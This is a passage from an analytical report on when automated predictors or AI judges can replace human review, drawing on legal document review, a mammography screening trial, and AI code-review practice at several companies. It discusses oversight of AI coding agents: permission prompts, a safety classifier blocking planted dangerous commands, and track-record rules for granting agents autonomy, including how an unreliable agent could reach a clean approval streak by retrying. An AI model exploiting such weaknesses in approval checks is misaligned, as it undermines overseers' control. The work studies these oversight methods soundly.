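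Grossman and Cormack then examined 211 responsive documents that the professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They classed 65% of the misses as clear mistakes and 31% as misreadings of the instructions, and considered only 4% open to debate. One reviewer missed an email whose sender planned to be "shredding" until 11am, although the request was for documents about shredding. Human disagreement on this task therefore seems to have come mostly from error, unlike the disputes over borderline papers at NeurIPS.

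The comparison may not represent legal software in general. Grossman and Cormack chose the two of the eleven teams that seemed most likely to beat human review, and Cormack had led one of them. The methods they tested were also far from fully automated. People read an average of 1.9% of the collection, and the software used their decisions to find more documents. Cormack's team had a person read every document before handing it over.

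The software's only unreviewed decision was which documents nobody would read, so lawyers need to check the documents it discards as well as those it selects. In a well-known 1985 study, legal searchers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents in a collection of 40,000, but had found only about 20%.

An elusion test is a common check that uses a random sample of the discarded documents. Suppose software selects 10,000 documents out of 100,000 and discards the rest. Reviewers read 1,500 of the discards and find that 15, or 1%, are responsive, which implies about 900 among all 90,000. If 8,100 of the selected documents are responsive, the software has found 90% of the total. If only 900 are, it has missed half. Lawyers therefore have to compare the estimated number of missed documents with the number found, rather than rely on a low error rate among the discards alone.

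Courts have accepted comparisons of this kind. In a 2012 opinion in *Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, which Grossman and Cormack quote in *Selected Court Citations*, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck wrote that a review method should aim to find more relevant documents and fewer irrelevant ones than another method would. He said the cost should be proportionate to the value of the case.

Language models can make the same kind of relevance judgement, but the earlier legal results may not apply to them. In the search tests described in the previous section, one model agreed poorly with human labels on one collection. Those tests used ordinary search queries and had no senior lawyer to settle disputes, so they are only indirect evidence about legal work.

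### Mammograms and later cancers

In Swedish breast-cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers in the MASAI trial tested whether software could reduce that work by randomly assigning 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

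The trial judged the software mainly by interval cancers, not by its agreement with radiologists. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Some were missed at screening, and others grew afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

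| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected)** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared)** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the rate of interval cancers with AI support could be at most 1.2 times the standard rate. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly met the margin. A large increase in interval cancers is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't show that AI support reduces them.

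The trial had to be very large because interval cancers are rare. Each group had about 53,000 women, so the rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cases. The researchers also checked for harm before those cancers could appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and standard reading found 5.1. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

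*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises later results in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If researchers had used the verdicts of two ordinary readers as the reference, any cancer that only AI-supported reading found would have counted against the software. The trial used later diagnoses instead, so it could count those cancers as correct detections.

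Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Detection rose by 1.4 per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so many of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening round anyway or never have caused symptoms. The European panel thinks overdiagnosis is an unlikely explanation because most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI-supported group, 75 against 89, but they report this descriptively, not as a test result.

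Transpara, the software used in the MASAI trial, changed while the trial was collecting its evidence. The trial used version 1.7. In a study of past Norwegian screening, version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1% for version 1.7, but both versions gave the highest score to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version is probably at least as good, but the trial's result strictly applies to the older one.

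In the trial, the software decided whether a second radiologist would read an examination, and at least one radiologist still read every one. The results therefore support replacing the second reader for most women, but they don't show what would happen if software cleared mammograms alone.

### What counted as evidence

| | What the machine was judged against | What the machine does | What people still do |
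|---|---|---|---|
| **Code tests** | Maintainers' merge decisions | Grades changes in a benchmark | Decide what to merge |
| **Research papers** | Conference decisions | Compares versions of an AI system | Decide what to publish |
| **Essays** | Human scores, overall and by subgroup, and independent measures | Gives scores | Score some essays by hand |
| **Legal documents** | An earlier review or a senior lawyer's rulings | Decides which documents nobody reads | Train the software and check samples |
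| **Mammograms** | Cancers found and missed | Decides whether one or two radiologists read | Read every examination |

Studies of code and paper review use one set of ordinary human verdicts as the reference, so every disagreement counts as a machine error, even if the reviewer was wrong. Essay scoring partly avoids this problem by adding independent measures. A senior lawyer can rule in the machine's favour, but that ruling still depends on one person's reading of the request. Later cancer diagnoses don't depend on what the screening radiologists thought, so MASAI could compare the two kinds of screening without treating either as correct.

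Stronger reference standards took more work to obtain. METR needed four maintainers, and Yamada and colleagues could use decisions that ICLR had already published, while MASAI followed more than 100,000 women for at least two years. Yet MASAI's researchers gave their software less authority than the legal teams gave theirs. A court may sanction a legal team that misses documents, but the team can sample the discarded documents and correct the search, whereas a cancer that screening misses may have spread by the time anyone finds it.

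## What level of agreement would justify replacing human review

No agreement rate is enough by itself to justify replacing human review, because the same rate can go with cheap mistakes or ruinous ones. The simplest case for replacement nevertheless starts from agreement. It is an argument from parity:

1. Human review is good enough now.
2. The predictor agrees with reviewers as well as they agree with each other.
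3. So replacing the reviewers with the predictor loses nothing.

Under this argument, the predictor has to meet no higher standard than the reviewers it replaces, and a team can use a procedure such as AltRA-Test to check the claim about agreement. But the conclusion follows only if the predictor's mistakes do no more harm than the reviewers' mistakes, and if review provides nothing besides a verdict.

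### Whether human review is good enough

The web-hosting company Vercel examined its records before automating part of its code review. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, people had approved over half of the pull requests without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. A quick approval of a simple change may be correct, so these figures don't show that reviewers missed anything.

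A more direct test is to plant something that reviewers should reject. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. The company's coding agent can ask users for permission before it runs a command, and they approve 97% of these requests. In the test, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

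The classifier and the testers gave the same verdict on 247 of the 1,053 commands, or 23%. Two testers who each independently refused 13.6% of commands would agree about 77% of the time. The classifier would therefore fail a parity test badly, although it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code. Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so the figures don't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. People are also more hurried when they approve a command in the middle of other work than when they review a finished change. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that people reject more when the question deserves some thought.

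If human review is weak, parity shows only that the predictor is about as weak. A defender of replacement can reply that the organisation would still get the same protection for less money. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that human review of AI-written code provides no genuine assurance, while the review queue delays everything else. Intercom, a software company, makes a related point in *AI is approving our pull requests*, which says that the code changes that caused its past outages had all passed human review. But when people review every change, any change that causes an outage must have passed review. The outages prove that reviewers make mistakes, but we can't tell from them how many other outages the reviewers prevented.

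An organisation can also improve weak review. After Vercel stopped requiring review of low-risk changes, each reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5. The share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, though some of that rise may come from the warning the system now posts on those changes. Still, a team that finds its reviewers approving changes without reading them carefully should compare the predictor with both what those reviewers do now and what they could do with a smaller queue.

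### Costly errors that an average hides

An agreement rate counts every disagreement equally. Suppose that 59 of Predictor A's 60 false approvals cost 100 each to fix, and the last one exposes customer data and costs 500,000. The average false approval costs about 8,400. If the team audits 100 of the 940 accepted changes, it has an 11% chance of finding the expensive one. Otherwise, it would conclude that false approvals cost 100 each. A reviewer who made as many false approvals and false rejections as Predictor A, but only cheap ones, would have the same agreement rate and do far less damage.

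The usual response is to keep human review for work where a mistake could do serious damage. Vercel always requires it for changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure, and for any change that touches 100 or more files. At Meta, according to Adams and colleagues, automated review excludes open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting rules. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, divide the actions of AI agents into 33 classes. Because a good record does not make an action reversible, they require approval for 13 of these classes however good the agent's record is, including deploying software, deleting repositories and changing access rights.

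But a model often does the sorting, and it can make mistakes too. Vercel's classifier labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk. Some of the rest may be harmless, and separate rules protect certain files, but dangerous changes outside those files could merge without anyone reading them. A team that relies on such a rule has to measure how many dangerous changes the sorting misses, because overall agreement on verdicts doesn't measure this.

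### What review provides besides a verdict

Reviewers also find out why work fails. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide whose author has helped over 30 companies set up evaluations, recommends that an expert write a critique with every pass or fail and the team then sort the failures by cause. In its illustration, 8 of 20 failures happened because the assistant didn't explain things that new users needed to know. The team could fix all eight together, but couldn't have found the common cause from 20 rejections without critiques. A language-model judge can write critiques too, but the guide's author thinks most of the benefit comes from people looking carefully at the data.

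Reviewing also keeps people familiar with the code and able to judge it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory from developers' writing on the subject, in which automated review undermines shared ownership, the spread of knowledge and reviewers' skill, while its effect on code quality is contested. Respondents to a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that learning programming techniques through review now matters less, but that keeping a mental model of the codebase still matters.

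*The End of Code Review* disputes this, claiming that agents can also spread knowledge and keep a team informed, at lower cost. At Meta, Adams and colleagues consider the trade-off between efficiency and shared knowledge favourable so far, because the automated changes differ from those that people typically review. They warn that this may change as automation expands. As a remedy, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes prompting reviewers to talk to each other instead of just approving an agent's summary. Most of this evidence is opinion, and none of it measures how fast reviewers lose skill. If reviewers do lose skill, the reference judgment gets worse too, and they might agree with the predictor more often only because they no longer notice its mistakes.

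Finally, a reviewer shares responsibility for what they approve. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) points out that tools cannot bear responsibility, and that developers in its survey expected people to keep checking AI-generated code, partly for legal reasons. Intercom holds the engineer who ships a change accountable for it, whether a person or a tool approved it. This makes clear whom to ask when something breaks, but that engineer may be the only person who has read the change. A predictor may improve record-keeping, however. Vercel found that 52% of approvals under mandatory review came with no documentation, while its classifier gives a reason for every label.

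### Five standards for replacement

A fixed cut-off, such as the minimum weighted kappa of 0.70 in essay scoring, is easy to check and hard to adjust after the results come in. In the guide's main example, the team reached over 90% agreement between its judge and one expert. About half of those outputs were failures, so the figure is more informative than the 90% agreement that a rule accepting everything reaches in the running example.

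Requiring a predictor to agree with reviewers as often as they agree with each other adjusts for the difficulty of the task, unlike a fixed cut-off. But it also treats the reviewers' mistakes as correct, so Anthropic's classifier would have failed for detecting what the testers missed.

A ceiling on the error rate among accepted outputs limits the mistakes that reach the product. Deng sets separate limits for wrongly approved and wrongly blocked payments, and also reports the share of approved money that was fraudulent, because a few errors can involve large payments. But a ceiling requires continuing audits, and auditors can be wrong.

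The choice between these standards can change which predictor passes. With a cut-off of 90% agreement, Predictor A passes (92%) and the stricter predictor fails (85.9%). With a ceiling of 5% on accepted errors, Predictor A fails (6.4%) and the stricter predictor passes (2.5%).

Measuring outcomes avoids relying on reviewers' opinions. The MASAI trial, for example, counted later cancers. Vercel let 671 low-risk changes merge without review, and its engineers reverted none of them. Vercel puts the upper limit on the true revert rate for these changes at 0.6%, below the 1% it was willing to accept. Of 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed, engineers reverted two, or 0.39%. The difference could easily be chance, and the two groups may not be alike because engineers chose which changes to send for review.

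Selection is a greater problem at Meta, where the automated system is designed to pick safe changes, which would cause fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues report that changes in this system are reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and cause production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. A footnote gives better evidence. Experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Intercom reports that its engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend code and 5.39% of human-written code, but this compares authors rather than reviewers. A trial that randomly assigned eligible changes to automated or human review would be much more convincing than any of these comparisons.

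Some people would rather have humans review part of the work permanently. This preserves reviewers' skill and supplies fresh human verdicts, but it keeps costing money, and the remaining reviewers may still rush. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for approvals in AI workflows, requires each automation rule to declare which cases it covers and what its checks can verify. Observed agreement alone does not authorise a rule, because the rule may go wrong on cases its checks do not cover.

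A limit on accepted errors seems the best of the five for deciding whether to stop reviewing a kind of work, with outcomes used to check the auditors. A team can derive the limit from its costs.

### The cost calculation

Suppose each human review costs 50 and each false approval costs *L*. For now, we assume human verdicts are correct and ignore false rejections. The predictor's cost is negligible by comparison (Vercel pays about 5 cents per assessment). The team can let Predictor A decide everything, use Predictor B and refer its 300 uncertain changes to people, or have people review all 1,000 changes.

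| | Human reviews | False approvals | Total cost | Cheapest when *L* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictor A alone** | 0 | 60 | 60*L* | below about 283 |
| **Predictor B with referral** | 300 | 7 | 15,000 + 7*L* | about 283 to 5,000 |
| **Full human review** | 1,000 | 0 | 50,000 | above 5,000 |

Switching from Predictor A to Predictor B with referral costs 15,000 in reviews and prevents 53 false approvals, or about 283 for each one prevented. Reviewing the other 700 changes costs another 35,000 and prevents the last 7, or 5,000 each. If a false approval costs 1,000, the total cost is 60,000 with Predictor A, 22,000 with Predictor B and referral, and 50,000 with human review of every change.

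For changes the predictor would otherwise accept, the general rule is to pay for human review if

share of bad changes × *L* > cost of one review

When *L* is 1,000, reviewing a group of changes is worthwhile if more than 5% of them are bad. When *L* is 10,000, that threshold drops to 0.5%. Predictor A's agreement with reviewers is 92% in both cases, so agreement alone can't determine whether it should replace human review.

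The rule also affects which changes people should review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) concludes that, with a fixed review budget, people should review the items whose probabilities are closest to 50%. That suits a team for which false approvals and false rejections are equally bad. If a false approval costs 1,000 and a review costs 50, people should also review changes with a predicted approval probability of 80% or 90%, and stop only at 95%.

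The calculation ignores false rejections, which is a serious simplification because a rule that rejected everything would cost nothing. The calculation can therefore compare only the three arrangements in the table. If each of Predictor A's 20 false rejections cost 100, its total cost would rise by 2,000, and referral would become cheaper once *L* exceeded about 245 instead of 283.

### When reviewers also miss bad changes

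Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 changes are truly bad, the predictors' error counts are correct, and reviewers miss a share *m* of the bad changes they see. Full human review then costs 50,000 + 100*mL*, and Predictor B with referral costs 15,000 + (7 + 93*m*)*L*.

| Share of bad changes that reviewers miss | Predictor A is cheapest | Predictor B with referral is cheapest | Full human review is cheapest |
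|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | below 283 | 283 to 5,000 | above 5,000 |
| **20%** | below 436 | 436 to 6,250 | above 6,250 |
| **50%** | below 2,308 | 2,308 to 10,000 | above 10,000 |
| **60% or more** | always | never | never |

Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands. If code reviewers missed bad changes at that rate, Predictor A would be the cheapest choice however much a false approval cost. But it would still let through 60 bad changes, so it might be sensible to fix the review process instead.

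Predictor B confidently accepts 7 bad changes, and the boundary for full human review depends on how many of them reviewers would catch. The table is calculated as if reviewers miss these as often as other bad changes. If they make the same mistakes as the predictor and would catch only one of the seven, reviewing all 700 changes would cost 35,000 and prevent one false approval, so full review would be worthwhile only if a false approval cost more than that. Reviewers who make different mistakes from the predictor are worth paying for even when their overall accuracy is no better.

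*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, includes the loss that remains after human review in its definition of cost. Under its procedure, teams measure how often reviewers accept a sample of the machine's errors and how often they change outputs that were right. The team then chooses a threshold for automatic acceptance that meets its limits on risk and reviewers' time, and tests it on new data. The team must not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. If no threshold meets all the limits, the system does not qualify.

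A team that has only its reviewers' verdicts can't fill in these tables directly. If the reviewers miss half of the bad changes, 100 recorded rejections correspond to about 200 bad changes, and the predictor's error rate measured against those verdicts is also wrong. Estimating *m* requires planting faults or reviewing a sample much more thoroughly.

### Relaxing approval on a track record

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international document on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, supports relaxing approval requirements gradually. Its companion report on AI agents accepts that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long tasks, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. If agents prove reliable, the requirements can be relaxed, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by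 default". The report advises developers to use performance data when deciding whether to relax them, but it does not specify how much reliability is enough.

Taneja and Weber, who work for a company that makes software for controlling agents, propose numbers using the same arithmetic as for clean audits. After ten approvals in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% takes 29 approvals in a row, 5% takes 59 and 2% takes 149. In their system, one rejection resets the count to zero, so an agent that fails 10% of the time would need about 202 reviews on average to reach 29 approvals in a row.

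They present those 202 approvals as the effort the procedure requires, but the figure also shows a weakness. An agent with an unacceptable 10% failure rate would eventually get its 29 clean approvals by luck, because the count restarts after each failure and the agent can keep trying. The 95% confidence applies only to a single attempt.

Taneja and Weber acknowledge another problem. Human reviewers stop some of the bad actions, so a clean record is partly evidence about the reviewers. The organisation needs to know the failure rate without review, which the approval record doesn't show. A team could estimate that rate by recording the predictor's verdicts for a period before anyone acts on them, and comparing them with independent human verdicts.

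Vercel began in roughly this way. Its classifier first labelled changes without affecting them, and the team spent about three weeks improving the prompt. Engineers could then see and dispute the labels, and low-risk changes started to merge without review only after that. The company had decided beforehand to stop if the revert rate exceeded three times the usual 1.7%, if deployment rollbacks tripled, or if engineers turned against the system. The revert limit was loose because engineers normally reverted well under 1% of low-risk changes, so that rate could have risen more than tenfold before reaching 5.1%.

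Meta sets different thresholds for different sources of changes. Adams and colleagues report that a set of instructions for an AI coding agent becomes trusted if it has 60 days without a production incident, few reverts, few human rejections and a minimum number of merged changes. Trusted sets can submit any change in the safer half of Meta's risk ranking, while others are limited to the safest 20%. The default for human-written changes is the safest 5%. Meta widened one threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50% and saw no decline in safety, although other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

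Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 changes and saw no reverts, but the true revert rate could still be as high as about 3%. In what they have published, none of the three companies bases its limits on how much harm a bad change could do. They start with safe work and expand while nothing goes wrong. That is reasonable when engineers can quickly undo a mistake, but it can fail with rare disasters, which may not show up until long after the expansion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* describes repeating the comparison with an expert at regular intervals and whenever something important changes, such as the model.

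### One reviewer, low-risk work or all review

Parity is a fair standard for replacing one reviewer of several. The remaining reviewers can outvote the predictor, they keep their reviewing skills, and their verdicts show whether it is getting worse. But this arrangement saves the least, because people still read every item.

When a predictor takes over only low-risk changes, only its agreement on those changes matters. Predictor B would agree with reviewers on only 90% of all changes, but it agrees with them on 99% of the 700 it decides. The team needs an upper limit on errors in the automated group and evidence that the sorting keeps dangerous changes out of it. Companies have tried this kind of replacement. Vercel merges 58% of the changes in its largest repository this way, and Intercom approves over 19% of its changes without a human reviewer. Engineers at both companies can still ask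 for a review. At Vercel, 43% of low-risk changes still get one, although 70% of those reviews contain no comments.

Replacing all human review requires the most evidence because the predictor would also decide the cases that companies now reserve for people, where mistakes do the most harm and past examples are rarest. Nobody has yet provided that evidence. Anthropic's classifier did much better than its testers, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

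A team that removes every reviewer loses its usual way of checking the predictor. If failures become obvious quickly and do little harm, the team can check the predictor against later outcomes instead of human verdicts. Otherwise, it would have to pay people to audit accepted work, and they would need to audit enough of it to stay good at the job.
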